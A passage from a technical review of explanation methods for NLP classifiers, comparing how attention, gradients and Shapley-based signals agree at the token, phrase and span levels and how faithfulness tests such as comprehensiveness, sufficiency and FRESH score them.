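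Grouping by phrase raises corrected agreement by nearly 0.06 for the two methods that agreed least with the others, slightly more than rounding could explain. Corrected agreement for plain gradients falls by 0.05, but part of this drop comes from the baseline. Plain gradients select 4.6 tokens, and the baseline is calculated as if the other methods did too, although they now select fewer than four. The average over the six methods is 0.30 for both tokens and phrases.

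For most methods, the choice of threshold affects agreement more than the choice of unit. Ignoring negative scores raises Partition SHAP's corrected agreement on tokens from 0.50 to 0.58, and Integrated Gradients' from −0.03 to 0.07. A researcher who changed the threshold and the unit together could credit phrases with an improvement that came from ignoring negative scores.

### Do phrases reveal agreement or create it?

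Kamp and colleagues argue that comparing methods token by token is too strict. If one method marks "are" and another marks "unloading", both have marked part of the same verb phrase, so counting this as disagreement exaggerates their differences. The shipyard example fits this view, as do the gains for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients under the stricter threshold.

However, if methods often chose different words from the same phrase, agreement on phrases should rise by more than the chance level does. Suppose two methods each select four tokens, one from each of four phrases, in the 24-token input described above. They share one token and choose different words in one other phrase. The Jaccard overlap is 1/7 on tokens and 2/6 on phrases. After correction for chance, these become 0.05 and 0.18, a gain of 0.13. In the two tables, no method's best agreement gains half as much. Differences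 in word choice within a phrase therefore explain at most a small part of the disagreement in this study, and most of the rise from 0.61 to 0.69 comes from the higher chance level.

The short phrases limit how much grouping could have changed agreement. Phrases average 1.6 tokens, so at least 40% of those in an average input are single tokens, for which the two comparisons are identical. With longer units, methods could more often choose different words from the same unit, but the agreement expected by chance would also rise further. Kamp and colleagues did not run a control that groups tokens at random, which could separate these effects.

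They warn that their choice of phrases may have affected the results. Punctuation marks count as separate phrases, so a method that marks the full stop after "ships" cannot match one that marks "ships". If some methods mark a full stop because an important word is nearby, this rule hides part of their agreement. Attaching the full stop to the phrase before it would remove that problem but raise the level of agreement expected by chance.

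They also caution that ignoring differences within a phrase may be reasonable for natural language inference but not for every task. In e-SNLI, sentences with different labels usually differ by more than one word, so they think it is fair to expect methods to find the same phrase rather than the same word. In other tasks, one word can decide the label. If a model reads hospital notes, a doctor would interpret an explanation that marks "no" in "no fever" very differently from one that marks "fever", but a phrase-level comparison would count the two as agreeing.

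### Other tasks, languages and attention

The phrase study covers one model, one task and English text, and there appears to be no direct replication. The closest parallel is in text summarization, where *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) compares explanations of whole articles with explanations of separate segments. For all pairs of methods, the top-k selections overlapped more within segments. For one pair that includes DeepLIFT, the overlap at k = 4 was above 0.85.

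Segmenting differs from grouping because the methods still select single tokens, but they select them from a shorter text, which raises the overlap expected by chance. Two random selections of four tokens share 4% of their tokens on average in a 100-token text and 20% in a 20-token segment. An overlap of 0.85 in a 20-token segment is still far too high to be chance. The smaller gains for other pairs are harder to interpret without a baseline for each length.

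Kamp and colleagues met a similar problem in later work, when they compared retrained models on three-sentence texts about causes and effects. The distribution of the top-ranked token across the three sentences differed little between models, with average distances of 0.03 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because there were only three positions to choose from. They retrained the models rather than changing the signal, but in both cases a coarser unit makes consistency easier to achieve.

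Studies that include attention do not measure how well signals agree on phrases. Sun and colleagues compare span explanations from attention and other signals with human annotations, and *ICE* (2026) compares the faithfulness of attention and gradients in six languages. *Tokengeist* (2026) compares words and sentences as units for tracing which parts of a conversation influenced a model's output. Average attention traced those parts better with sentences, while another method, AttnTrace, did better with words.

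According to *Tokengeist*, attention gets this result because it tends to concentrate on punctuation and special tokens, and averaging over a sentence dilutes these spikes. If so, grouping could bring attention closer to gradients for a reason that the six methods in the phrase study cannot reveal. The test used only 20 conversations and measured quality rather than agreement, so it does not show whether grouping has this effect.

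Kamp's PhD thesis *Interpreting the Methods that Interpret Language Models* (September 2026) lists the size of the unit among the choices that affect how reliable explanation methods are. A direct test would compare attention and gradients on tokens, on phrases and on random groups of tokens matched to the phrases in size, with a chance baseline for each.

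## Tests that change the input or plant a known answer

Changing the input tests an explanation more directly than comparing signals does, because agreement between signals cannot show which explanation reflects the model. If an explanation marks the words a model relied on, removing those words should change the output, and keeping only those words should preserve it. Researchers can also plant a word in the training data that gives away the label, so they know in advance which word a good explanation should mark.

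### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that support their predictions with extracts from the input, established the two standard scores. Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class on the full input x. Let p(R) be the probability of that class when the model sees only the selected text R, and p(x∖R) the probability when it sees everything except R. Then

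comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖R), and

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R).

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness but, in this form, low sufficiency. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, reverse the second score so that higher is better for both. They also scale both scores using p(∅), the probability of the same class on a blank input. As long as no altered input gets a higher probability than the original, their formulas reduce to

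normalised comprehensiveness = (p(x) − p(x∖R)) / (p(x) − p(∅)), and

normalised sufficiency = (p(R) − p(∅)) / (p(x) − p(∅)).

Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and a classifier gives it a 0.95 probability of being positive, compared with 0.50 for a blank input. The probability is 0.90 with only "superb" and 0.92 with everything except "superb". An explanation that marks only "superb" has a sufficiency of 0.40/0.45 = 0.89 but a comprehensiveness of 0.03/0.45 = 0.07. If removing both words lowers the probability to 0.55, an explanation that marks both has a comprehensiveness of 0.89. A low comprehensiveness score can therefore mean that an explanation left out a substitute, even though the word it marked was important. The phrase "not bad" can cause the reverse problem, because removing "not" may change the prediction even though "not" alone is little evidence of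 a positive review.

Chrysostomou and Aletras applied both scores to BERT classifiers of film, restaurant and product reviews, averaging over selections of 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. The table gives the normalised comprehensiveness on test data from the same source as the training data.

| Dataset | Random | Attention | Gradient times input | Attention weighted by its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
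| SST | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| IMDB | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Yelp | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Amazon digital music | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Amazon pantry | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Amazon musical instruments | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

For these classifiers, replacing attention with gradient times input changes comprehensiveness by 0.01 to 0.08, with attention doing better on only two of the six datasets. On sufficiency, attention does better on four. Weighting attention by its gradient makes a larger difference, raising comprehensiveness by 0.06 to 0.26 compared with attention alone.

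Such scores have to be compared with the random column to be interpreted. When a classifier trained on Yelp was tested on film reviews, DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness rose from 0.16 on Yelp to 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB, but the random score also rose, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19. DeepLIFT's advantage over random selections was therefore 0.04 on all three datasets, so its higher scores don't show that its explanations improved on unfamiliar text. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend judging explanations by their advantage over random selections.

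### Damaged inputs and unequal amounts of text

Deleting words produces text unlike the training data. If a classifier receives "gorgeous seductive" instead of a full sentence, its output may change because the input is strange, regardless of which words are missing. Deleting the phrase "with great skill" can also leave a normal sentence, while deleting three scattered words usually does not. Scattered tokens could therefore score higher on comprehensiveness simply because removing them disrupts the sentence more. A fair test would compare each explanation with random selections of the same size and arrangement.

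Longer explanations have an advantage on both scores. Suppose a signal selects four random tokens from a 24-token input divided into two-token spans. The spans containing those tokens together hold about 7.5 tokens on average, so removing them removes nearly twice as much text. Any resulting gain in comprehensiveness may come entirely from the extra text removed, rather than from phrases being better units.

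Attribution methods can also select different amounts of text without anyone choosing a larger k. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, by Huang and Chan, examines this problem in two existing measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Both treat each attribution score, which lies between 0 and 1, as a probability. Soft-NS, a version of sufficiency, keeps a token's embedding with that probability and otherwise sets it to zero. Soft-NC, a version of comprehensiveness, removes the embedding with that probability. Both measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. The expected number of selected tokens is the sum of the scores, so a method with generally higher scores selects more text.

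On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, attention selected 17 words on average, plain gradients 21 and random scores 80. The Soft-NS score was 0.052 for attention, 0.087 for plain gradients and 0.132 for random scores. Taken at face value, these results would mean random scores explained the model better than attention or plain gradients did.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power that makes the average equal a target π. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 have an average of 0.29. Taking square roots gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, with an average of 0.45. A method that gave these larger scores directly would rank the tokens in the same order but keep more text in the original Soft-NS test. With a target of 0.45, both methods would get the same result.

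The researchers repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve. With equal amounts of text, the differences in sufficiency between signals nearly disappear. Averaged over five datasets, the scores for attention, plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients differ by no more than about 0.01 in both Llama and Mistral. Random scores do worse by 0.07 to 0.10.

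The results for comprehensiveness are less consistent. In one of the two models, the three gradient methods average 0.86 to 0.88, attention 0.77 and random scores 0.78. But this ordering depends on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions on which every method scores above 1.5. Without BoolQ, attention averages 0.57 and the gradient methods 0.54 to 0.55. In the other model, all four signals are within 0.01 of random scores. Huang and Chan find that attribution methods beat random scores only when π is above about 0.5. Explanations usually highlight far fewer words than that, so these results give little reason to trust a short list of top tokens.

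Tests also differ in whether the model recalculates its attention after the input changes. In the earlier example "dull but charming", "but" matters only because it draws attention away from its neighbours. If a test removes the content of "but" and keeps the original attention weights, the output does not change. Huang and Chan offer both versions and use recalculated attention for their main results.

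### Attention and gradients against random selections

*ICE*, by Basu and Chakraborty (March 2026), compares attention and gradients in seven language models: GPT-2, LFM2, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek. The models have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones. For each input, the test keeps the 20% of tokens the explanation ranks highest, alters the rest and calculates the normalised sufficiency. It then repeats this with 50 random selections of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the share of random selections it beats, so a win rate of about 50% means it does no better than chance.

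The researchers either delete the remaining tokens or replace them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that might indicate a label. Replacement preserves the input's length but not its grammar.

They illustrate the method with "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", which a model rates positive with a score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for a blank input. Keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the rest gives 0.72, so the explanation preserves 79% of the original effect (0.22/0.28). It also beats 46 of 50 random selections. Replacing the rest instead of deleting it gives 0.61, which lowers the preserved share to 39% and the win rate from 92% to 68%.

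The main experiment used 500 inputs from each of four English datasets. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the win rates of attention and gradients under deletion.

| Dataset | Average difference | Largest difference | Models in which attention did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 10.1 | 21.7 | 7 of 7 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 5.2 | 14.4 | 6 of 7 |
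| e-SNLI | 17.5 | 34.5 | 6 of 7 |
| AG News | 10.4 | 22.1 | 6 of 7 |

Attention did better than gradients in 25 of the 28 comparisons, with an average difference of 10.8 points. Of the 56 win rates under deletion, 18 were below the 50% expected from a random explanation, 14 of them from gradients and 4 from attention. In several film sentences, the gradients of Llama 3.1 marked "a" and ignored the adjectives. Six of the 18 low win rates may be due to chance, because they fall between roughly 47.4% and 52.6%, the range in which a random explanation would average in 95% of experiments with 500 inputs.

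Changing how the test alters the input can reverse the order of the signals. One example is Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI.

| Model and signal, on e-SNLI | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, gradients | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1, attention | 85.2% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1, gradients | 97.2% | 90.1% |

Attention in Llama 3.2 is 3 points ahead of gradients with deletion but 41 points behind with replacement, although the model and its explanations are the same. Replacement words that hint at a label are unlikely to explain the drop. Basu and Chakraborty found such words in 3.7% of the 490 inputs they checked. If the rate on e-SNLI is similar, these words could change the average win rate by at most 3.7 points, while attention lost 44 points.

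Attention's win rate usually changed much less. Switching from deletion to replacement changed it by 6.5 points on average across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, less than the average difference between attention and gradients under deletion. In 5 of the 28 combinations, the switch moved attention's win rate across 55%, the level the researchers treat as positive evidence of faithfulness.

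Whether attention or gradients scored higher also depended on how tokens were removed and how the prompt was worded. In a trial with GPT-2 on 100 inputs from SST-2, attention scored 59.8% and gradients 52.8% when tokens were deleted. When a symbol for unknown words replaced the tokens instead, gradients scored 22.0% and attention 12.9%. Both of these scores were far below chance, and Basu and Chakraborty consider such symbols unsuitable for models that generate text. On SST-2, GPT-2's attention scored 10.7 points higher than its gradients with a standard prompt, but 11.8 points lower with a minimal prompt.

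Signals can also score alike when their explanations are poor. On French film reviews, GPT-2's attention had a win rate of 15.8% and its gradients 14.8%, so both did far worse than random selections. These values are uncertain because another table in the study gives 49.0% and 49.6% for the same model, language and share of tokens. But in both tables the two signals differ by no more than one percentage point, and neither beats chance.

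### Do long texts bring the signals together?

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the choice of signal matters less for long texts. They say that attention and gradients differ by less than 2.1 points on IMDB but by up to 11.8 on SST-2. These numbers come from an experiment that varied GPT-2's prompt. With the three IMDB prompts, GPT-2 classified only 42%, 20% and 2% of the reviews correctly, so the experiment is weak evidence about explanations of a working classifier.

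The study's own main results show a larger difference on long texts. Under deletion, attention and gradients differed by an average of 5.2 points on IMDB across the seven models. The difference was 14.4 points for DeepSeek and below 2.1 only for GPT-2. The average is still about half the 10.1 points on SST-2, so a weaker version of the claim fits these data. Part of the decrease may be a ceiling effect, since Qwen's win rates on IMDB were already 94.9% with attention and 91.4% with gradients.

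The BERT results in the study's appendix show the opposite pattern. The sufficiency scores of attention and gradients differed by only 0.004 on SST-2 but by 0.134 on IMDB. With LIME and Integrated Gradients included, the spread rose from 0.22 on SST-2 to 0.37 on IMDB. Length alone therefore doesn't predict how much the choice of signal matters.

In these experiments, *ICE* ranks individual tokens and does not group them. A preliminary extension to only 50 maths problems does not compare signals, but it shows that the choice of unit can greatly change the score for how necessary the removed text was. When whole reasoning steps replaced tokens as the unit, this score rose from 0.13 to 0.80 for DeepSeek-R1-7B but fell from 0.48 to 0.08 for Qwen3-0.6B.

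### Contiguous text and scattered tokens

Earlier studies of BERT-style classifiers compared contiguous text with scattered tokens directly. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoided the problem of damaged inputs by training a new classifier on the shortened texts. Their method, called FRESH, has three steps:

- A classifier learns the task from full texts, and attention or gradients score its input tokens.
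- FRESH keeps either the k highest-scoring tokens or the run of k neighbouring tokens with the highest total score.
- A new classifier learns the task from the selected text alone, and its F1 score on test data shows how useful that text is.

The selected text is a faithful explanation of the new classifier in the sense that this classifier received no other input. However, the F1 score does not show which of the selected words it used, or whether the original classifier relied on them.

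The table shows the average F1 scores. Evidence Inference contains questions about the results of medical trials, MultiRC tests reading comprehension, and Movies consists of long film reviews.

| Dataset and share of text kept | Attention, scattered | Gradients, scattered | Attention, contiguous | Gradients, contiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 20% | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| AG News, 20% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
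| Evidence Inference, 10% | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Movies, 30% | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC, 20% | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The average difference between attention and gradients is 0.052 for scattered tokens and 0.040 for contiguous text. Contiguous text reduces the difference on three datasets, leaves it unchanged on Movies and increases it slightly on MultiRC. The average reduction of 0.012 is small compared with the variation between training runs. On Evidence Inference, for example, the F1 score for contiguous text chosen by attention ranged from 0.59 to 0.73 across random seeds.

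Chrysostomou and Aletras repeated the test on their review datasets and found a clearer effect. The table compares attention with gradient times input and gives the spread over four signals: these two, DeepLIFT, and attention weighted by its gradient. All values are F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Dataset and share of text kept | Attention and gradient times input, scattered | The same signals, contiguous | Spread, scattered | Spread, contiguous |
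|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 20% | 81.1, 76.3 | 80.7, 77.8 | 11.4 | 9.3 |
| IMDB, 2% | 80.4, 59.8 | 75.6, 62.7 | 28.1 | 20.5 |
| Yelp, 10% | 90.4, 70.5 | 81.7, 81.8 | 23.5 | 10.1 |
| Amazon digital music, 20% | 63.4, 51.9 | 60.1, 55.9 | 14.2 | 9.9 |

Contiguous text reduces the spread on all four datasets, from an average of about 19 points to 12. The average difference between attention and gradient times input falls from 14.2 points to 5.0. This is the strongest evidence from these studies that the choice of signal matters less with larger units.

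The signals' scores get closer partly because the better signals score lower. On all four datasets, contiguous text raises the score for gradient times input and lowers the scores for the other three signals. *Enjoy the Salience* (2021) also reports lower scores for contiguous text than for scattered tokens when attention is used to select them. For a researcher who wants the most useful text, scattered tokens chosen by gradient-weighted attention would be best, even though scores differ more between signals with scattered tokens.

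The comparison leaves out Integrated Gradients because many of its values in the study's tables are identical to another signal's. For example, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT have the same F1 score (82.5) and the same standard deviation for contiguous text on IMDB. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that Integrated Gradients benefits greatly from contiguous text because its F1 score on this dataset rises from 59.7 to 82.5, but a copying error could have produced that result.

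Neither study trained classifiers on random text, so we cannot tell from the classifier scores how much of the smaller spread would arise by chance. A test with people in the FRESH study suggests that chance could have a large effect. Jain and colleagues asked annotators to classify 100 inputs from each of two datasets using only the selected text. "Best FRESH selection" refers to text from the best-performing versions of the method.

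| Text shown to people | Movies, accuracy | MultiRC, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random scattered tokens | 65% | 58% |
| Best FRESH selection, scattered | 87% | 65% |
| Random contiguous text | 84% | 65% |
| Best FRESH selection, contiguous | 92% | 69% |

On Movies, choosing the text with FRESH instead of at random raised accuracy by 22 points for scattered tokens but only 8 for contiguous text. On MultiRC, the gains were 7 and 4 points. A random passage already contains useful context, so using a signal to choose one helps less. If the same is true of classifiers, the smaller spread for contiguous text may not mean that the signals found the same evidence.

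These passages were also much longer than phrases. Reviews in Movies average 728 tokens, so keeping 30% means selecting about 218 neighbouring tokens. The results therefore apply to one long extract per text, not to explanations made of several short phrases. FRESH uses the signal's scores to choose where the extract starts and ends, so changing the signal can change those borders.

FRESH and deletion tests may also favour different signals. Across 18 combinations of training and test data, Chrysostomou and Aletras compared the signals' ranking by F1 score with their rankings by sufficiency and by comprehensiveness. Only 4 of the 36 correlations were statistically significant. But with five signals, a correlation must be about 0.9 to be significant, so many of the other results are inconclusive.

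*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) also found that the choice of signal affects FRESH scores. DeepLIFT and gradient-weighted attention gave the best results with scattered tokens. On Yelp, the classifier trained on tokens chosen by DeepLIFT had an F1 score of 97.1, slightly higher than the 96.9 with the full text.

### Choosing the signal separately for each input

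A signal that works best on average may not work best on every input. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, therefore choose a signal separately for each input. They build one explanation from each of six signals, including attention, gradient times input and LIME. They then mask each explanation in turn and keep the one that changes the model's output probabilities most when masked. The same procedure can choose the explanation's length and whether it consists of scattered tokens or contiguous text.

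When the procedure chose only the signal, its explanations were significantly more comprehensive on all four datasets than those from any fixed signal. But comprehensiveness measures almost the same thing as the selection rule, so some improvement is inevitable. If all six explanations were random and their effects were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, choosing the largest effect would raise the average by about 0.13. A fair control would use the same rule to choose the best of six random selections.

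Sufficiency is more independent evidence, because the procedure does not select for it directly. The chosen explanations were significantly more sufficient than those from a fixed signal in 18 of 24 comparisons. This supports the idea that different signals suit different inputs.

The procedure chooses a signal for the user, but it does not make the signals more stable. One explanation may come from attention and the next from gradients, and a reader might mistake the change of signal for a difference in how the model processed the two texts. Masking also damages the input, so the procedure may favour words whose removal disrupts the model over words the model relied on.

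### Planted shortcuts

Suppose researchers add the meaningless word "zq" to some training reviews and label all of those reviews positive. If the classifier learns this shortcut, adding "zq" to a negative review should change its prediction to positive. A good explanation of the new prediction should mark "zq". Unlike deletion, inserting "zq" does not make the input unfamiliar to the classifier, because the training data contained "zq".

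The researchers must check that the model uses the shortcut. If the review already contains "superb", the model might predict positive without relying on "zq", and a faithful explanation could mark "superb" instead. Negative reviews with "zq" added make a better test because the rest of the text supports the negative label.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), by Bastings and colleagues, develops this approach for text classifiers. It provides a protocol and two measures of how well explanations reveal the words a model uses as shortcuts, and applies them to different versions of four popular explanation methods. Some versions that earlier work had dismissed found the shortcuts better than versions it had recommended. A comparison of attention with gradients can therefore depend on details such as whether the gradient score is the gradient's norm or its product with the input.

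Other studies used data with a known structure. Loncour and colleagues trained classifiers to detect the name "John", so there was a correct answer whenever the name was present. Kamp and colleagues used random labels, so no word could help. *ICE* includes a check on what it calls known outcomes, but nobody planted the answers. In four film sentences, the gradients of Llama 3.1 marked words such as "a" instead of the descriptive adjectives, and both deletion and replacement gave a win rate of 0%. These explanations did poorly on both tests, but without a planted cue the researchers could not tell which words the model used.

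Researchers could test grouping directly by planting a phrase instead of a single word. They could make a two-word phrase predict the label when neither word does so alone, then check whether attention and gradients each find the phrase. They would need to allow for chance, since randomly chosen tokens are more likely to include part of a given phrase than a given word. A method that finds the phrase might still explain ordinary predictions poorly, because the model may base those on many weak clues instead of one decisive phrase.

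## One experiment with three signals at three levels of grouping

Sun and colleagues tested attention, a gradient method and a deletion method on single tokens, pairs of tokens and spans, using the same models and inputs. Agreement with human annotators varied slightly less between signals for spans than for single tokens. However, random selections often agreed with the annotators just as well, and other measures gave mixed results.

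### Three signals and three units

The researchers fine-tuned BERT and BART on SNLI and FEVER. Both models have an encoder that reads the input, and BART also has a decoder that generates output. In FEVER, a model classifies whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. The four classifiers had F1 scores of 85% to 89% on test data.

The experiment used Shapley values, attention and Integrated Gradients to explain each classifier's predictions. Each signal scored single tokens and pairs made of one token from each part of the input. Span interactions were then built from the pair scores.

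Scoring a pair requires a different formula from scoring a token, so each signal changes somewhat with the unit.

| Signal | Score of a single token | Score of a token pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | Average effect of adding the token | Average effect of adding either token, counting only cases where the other is already present |
| Attention | Attention between the token and the first token of the input | Average attention between the two tokens |
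| Integrated Gradients | Gradients with respect to the token's embedding, accumulated along a path | Gradients with respect to the attention links between the two tokens, accumulated in a similar way and combined across layers |

Comparing single tokens with spans therefore changes both the unit and the quantity measured. Token pairs give a cleaner comparison with spans, because both use the same pair scores.

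A high Shapley score for a pair doesn't necessarily mean that its tokens interact. With both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, the formula gives the pair a score of ½ both for f = x₁x₂, where the tokens matter only together, and for f = x₁ + x₂, where they don't interact.

The attention scores depend on which attention head is used. Sun and colleagues follow Ray Choudhury and colleagues, who divide the vector that BERT classifies into one slice per head and choose the head whose slice seems to contribute most to the prediction. But the rest of the layer mixes the heads' outputs before they reach this vector, so a slice does not come from a single head. Another head might be equally reasonable and give different results.

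### How clustering sets the span borders

The method for building span interactions also comes from Ray Choudhury and colleagues, who used it with attention. The Louvain algorithm groups tokens into spans using the pair scores as link strengths, so the span borders depend on the signal.

Suppose the evidence is "Lund paints portraits" and the claim is "Lund sculpts". Two signals give the following invented pair scores.

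| Evidence token | Signal A: "Lund" in claim | Signal A: "sculpts" | Signal B: "Lund" in claim | Signal B: "sculpts" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lund | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| paints | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| portraits | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The algorithm starts with every token in its own group and moves tokens for as long as this increases modularity. Modularity is the share of link strength that falls within groups, minus the share one would expect if the links were random but each token kept its total strength. If the links have no direction, moving a single token into a group changes modularity by

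w/m − sS/(2m²),

where w is the strength of the token's links to the group, s is the token's total link strength, S is the group's total link strength, and m is the strength of all links in the network, here 10.

Under both signals, "Lund" in the evidence joins "Lund" in the claim. The next token, "paints", has a total strength of 4. Under signal A, it joins "sculpts", which raises modularity by 3/10 − (4 × 5)/200 = 0.20, while joining the two "Lund" tokens would lower it by 0.08. Under signal B, "paints" joins the "Lund" tokens, which raises modularity by 3/10 − (4 × 11)/200 = 0.08, compared with 0.04 for joining "sculpts". Finally, "portraits" joins "sculpts" under both signals.

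Signal A therefore produces the span interactions "Lund"–"Lund" and "paints portraits"–"sculpts". Signal B produces "Lund paints"–"Lund" and "portraits"–"sculpts". The span borders differ even though each evidence token has the same total strength under both signals.

The spans also don't have to be meaningful phrases, as "Lund paints" shows. Ray Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge this weakness with examples from SNLI. Their method correctly linked "ocean waves" to "beach" in one input, but linked "feeling" to "is" in another and "while" to "watches" in a third.

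This problem may also affect explanations built from the spans. In a 2026 PhD thesis, Sun describes a system that uses span interactions to write explanations of a fact-checking model's uncertainty. The version that followed the extracted spans more closely was more faithful, but people found the looser version more helpful. Sun suggests that the spans were too fragmentary and left out context that people needed.

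### Equalising the amount of text

Span interactions usually contain more tokens than the other units, which would give them an advantage in tests that remove or keep text. Sun and colleagues therefore count the distinct tokens in the highest-scoring span interactions and select enough single tokens or token pairs to match that number. For example, if the top three span interactions contain 11 distinct tokens, the single-token explanation consists of the top 11 tokens.

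This makes the comparison between units fairer, but the amount of text may still differ between signals, because the formula takes the number of tokens from the span explanation and each signal produces its own explanation. In the example above, the highest-scoring span interaction contains two tokens under signal A and three under signal B. If the researchers applied the formula separately for each signal, part of the spread could come from such differences in length.

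### Agreement with human annotators

The human annotations come from SpanEx, a dataset that Ray Choudhury and colleagues built from 3,865 SNLI inputs and 3,206 FEVER inputs. Three annotators linked spans in one part of each input to spans in the other and labelled each link as a synonym, an antonym or a hypernym (one span is more general than the other). The researchers added exact word matches automatically.

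Annotators knew the correct label and had to justify it. They had to mark at least one antonym for a contradiction and include every token of the hypothesis in a link for an entailment. The annotations therefore explain the correct answer, even when a model gave a different one.

Sun and colleagues measured agreement with average precision. To compute it, they went down each ranking, noted at each correct token what share of the tokens so far were correct, and averaged these shares. If an input has two correct tokens, ranked first and third, the score is (1 + ⅔)/2, or 83%.

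The table shows token-level agreement, which ignores how tokens or spans are paired. The spread is calculated from the study's unrounded scores.

| Model and dataset | Unit | Shapley | Attention | Integrated Gradients | Spread | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | Single tokens | 75.5 | 77.6 | 70.7 | 6.9 | 76.3 |
| | Token pairs | 74.9 | 79.6 | 73.2 | 6.4 | 75.0 |
| | Span interactions | 75.6 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 2.6 | 77.0 |
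| BERT, FEVER | Single tokens | 58.1 | 56.9 | 61.1 | 4.2 | 63.1 |
| | Token pairs | 66.9 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 3.6 | 65.9 |
| | Span interactions | 67.0 | 68.7 | 72.2 | 5.3 | 67.5 |
| BART, SNLI | Single tokens | 65.7 | 73.7 | 70.4 | 8.0 | 73.3 |
| | Token pairs | 84.9 | 75.9 | 86.1 | 10.1 | 75.3 |
| | Span interactions | 80.2 | 76.3 | 82.8 | 6.5 | 70.0 |
| BART, FEVER | Single tokens | 59.4 | 52.2 | 57.6 | 7.3 | 60.9 |
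| | Token pairs | 67.0 | 63.4 | 71.0 | 7.6 | 68.1 |
| | Span interactions | 68.8 | 65.3 | 70.2 | 4.9 | 69.5 |

The spread is smaller for span interactions than for single tokens in three of the four settings, and averages 4.8 points for spans and 6.6 for tokens. Token pairs are a cleaner comparison and give a similar result. Their spread averages 6.9 points and is larger than the spread for spans in three settings. But even if spans were only as stable as tokens or pairs, they would have the smaller spread in at least three of four independent settings 31% of the time.

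Most of the improvement disappears if one compares only attention and Integrated Gradients. Their average difference is 4.9 points for single tokens and 4.2 for span interactions. For BART on SNLI, attention agrees with people 3.3 points more than Integrated Gradients does on single tokens, but 6.5 points less on spans.

The random baselines make the smaller spread for spans less meaningful. For BERT on SNLI, the three signals score between 75.6 and 78.3 on spans, and random spans score 77.0. The signals may look stable here because none does much better than chance. Across all settings, span interactions beat their random baseline in 7 of 12 cases, and single tokens do so in only 2. BART on SNLI provides the best evidence for spans, since all three signals beat the baseline by at least 6 points, but it also has the largest spread of the four settings for spans.

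Random selections score so well because the annotations cover much of the text. If people had marked 18 of an input's 24 tokens, a random ranking would average about 77%. Sun and colleagues describe the words highlighted in e-SNLI as the standard for single tokens on SNLI, but people marked only about four words per input there. With so few words marked, a random ranking would score about 27%, so they probably used SpanEx for the scores in the table.

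The baselines also vary. Random spans on SNLI score 77.0 in the BERT comparison and 70.0 in the BART comparison, although the human annotations are the same. This may be partly because the baseline uses the average number of tokens in each model's span explanations. But the gap is larger than any of the four spreads for span interactions, so small differences between those spreads are weak evidence.

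### Scoring whole pairs

Two signals can agree on tokens and still differ greatly in their span interactions. In the example about Lund, each signal's two span interactions together contain all five tokens, so the signals would match perfectly at the token level even though they share no span interaction. If people had linked "Lund" to "Lund" and "paints portraits" to "sculpts", signal A would match both links and signal B would match neither.

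Sun and colleagues therefore also compared whole pairs with the pairs people had linked. The table gives the scores for Shapley values, attention and Integrated Gradients, in that order.

| Model and dataset | Span interactions | Spread | Random | Token pairs | Spread | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 30.2, 57.4, 39.4 | 27.2 | 33.8 | 29.0, 37.0, 35.1 | 8.0 | 23.4 |
| BERT, FEVER | 19.9, 28.1, 27.5 | 8.2 | 19.3 | 4.0, 10.3, 21.3 | 17.3 | 10.2 |
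| BART, SNLI | 37.4, 47.3, 34.2 | 13.2 | 28.3 | 32.4, 35.2, 33.1 | 2.8 | 13.8 |
| BART, FEVER | 22.9, 20.7, 18.7 | 4.1 | 16.8 | 4.7, 2.6, 10.5 | 7.9 | 8.6 |

For BERT on SNLI, the spread is 27.2 points for span interactions and 8.0 points for token pairs. The span spread is about ten times as large as the spread at the token level. On FEVER, span interactions have about half the spread of token pairs in both models. The effect of grouping on stability therefore depends on the dataset.

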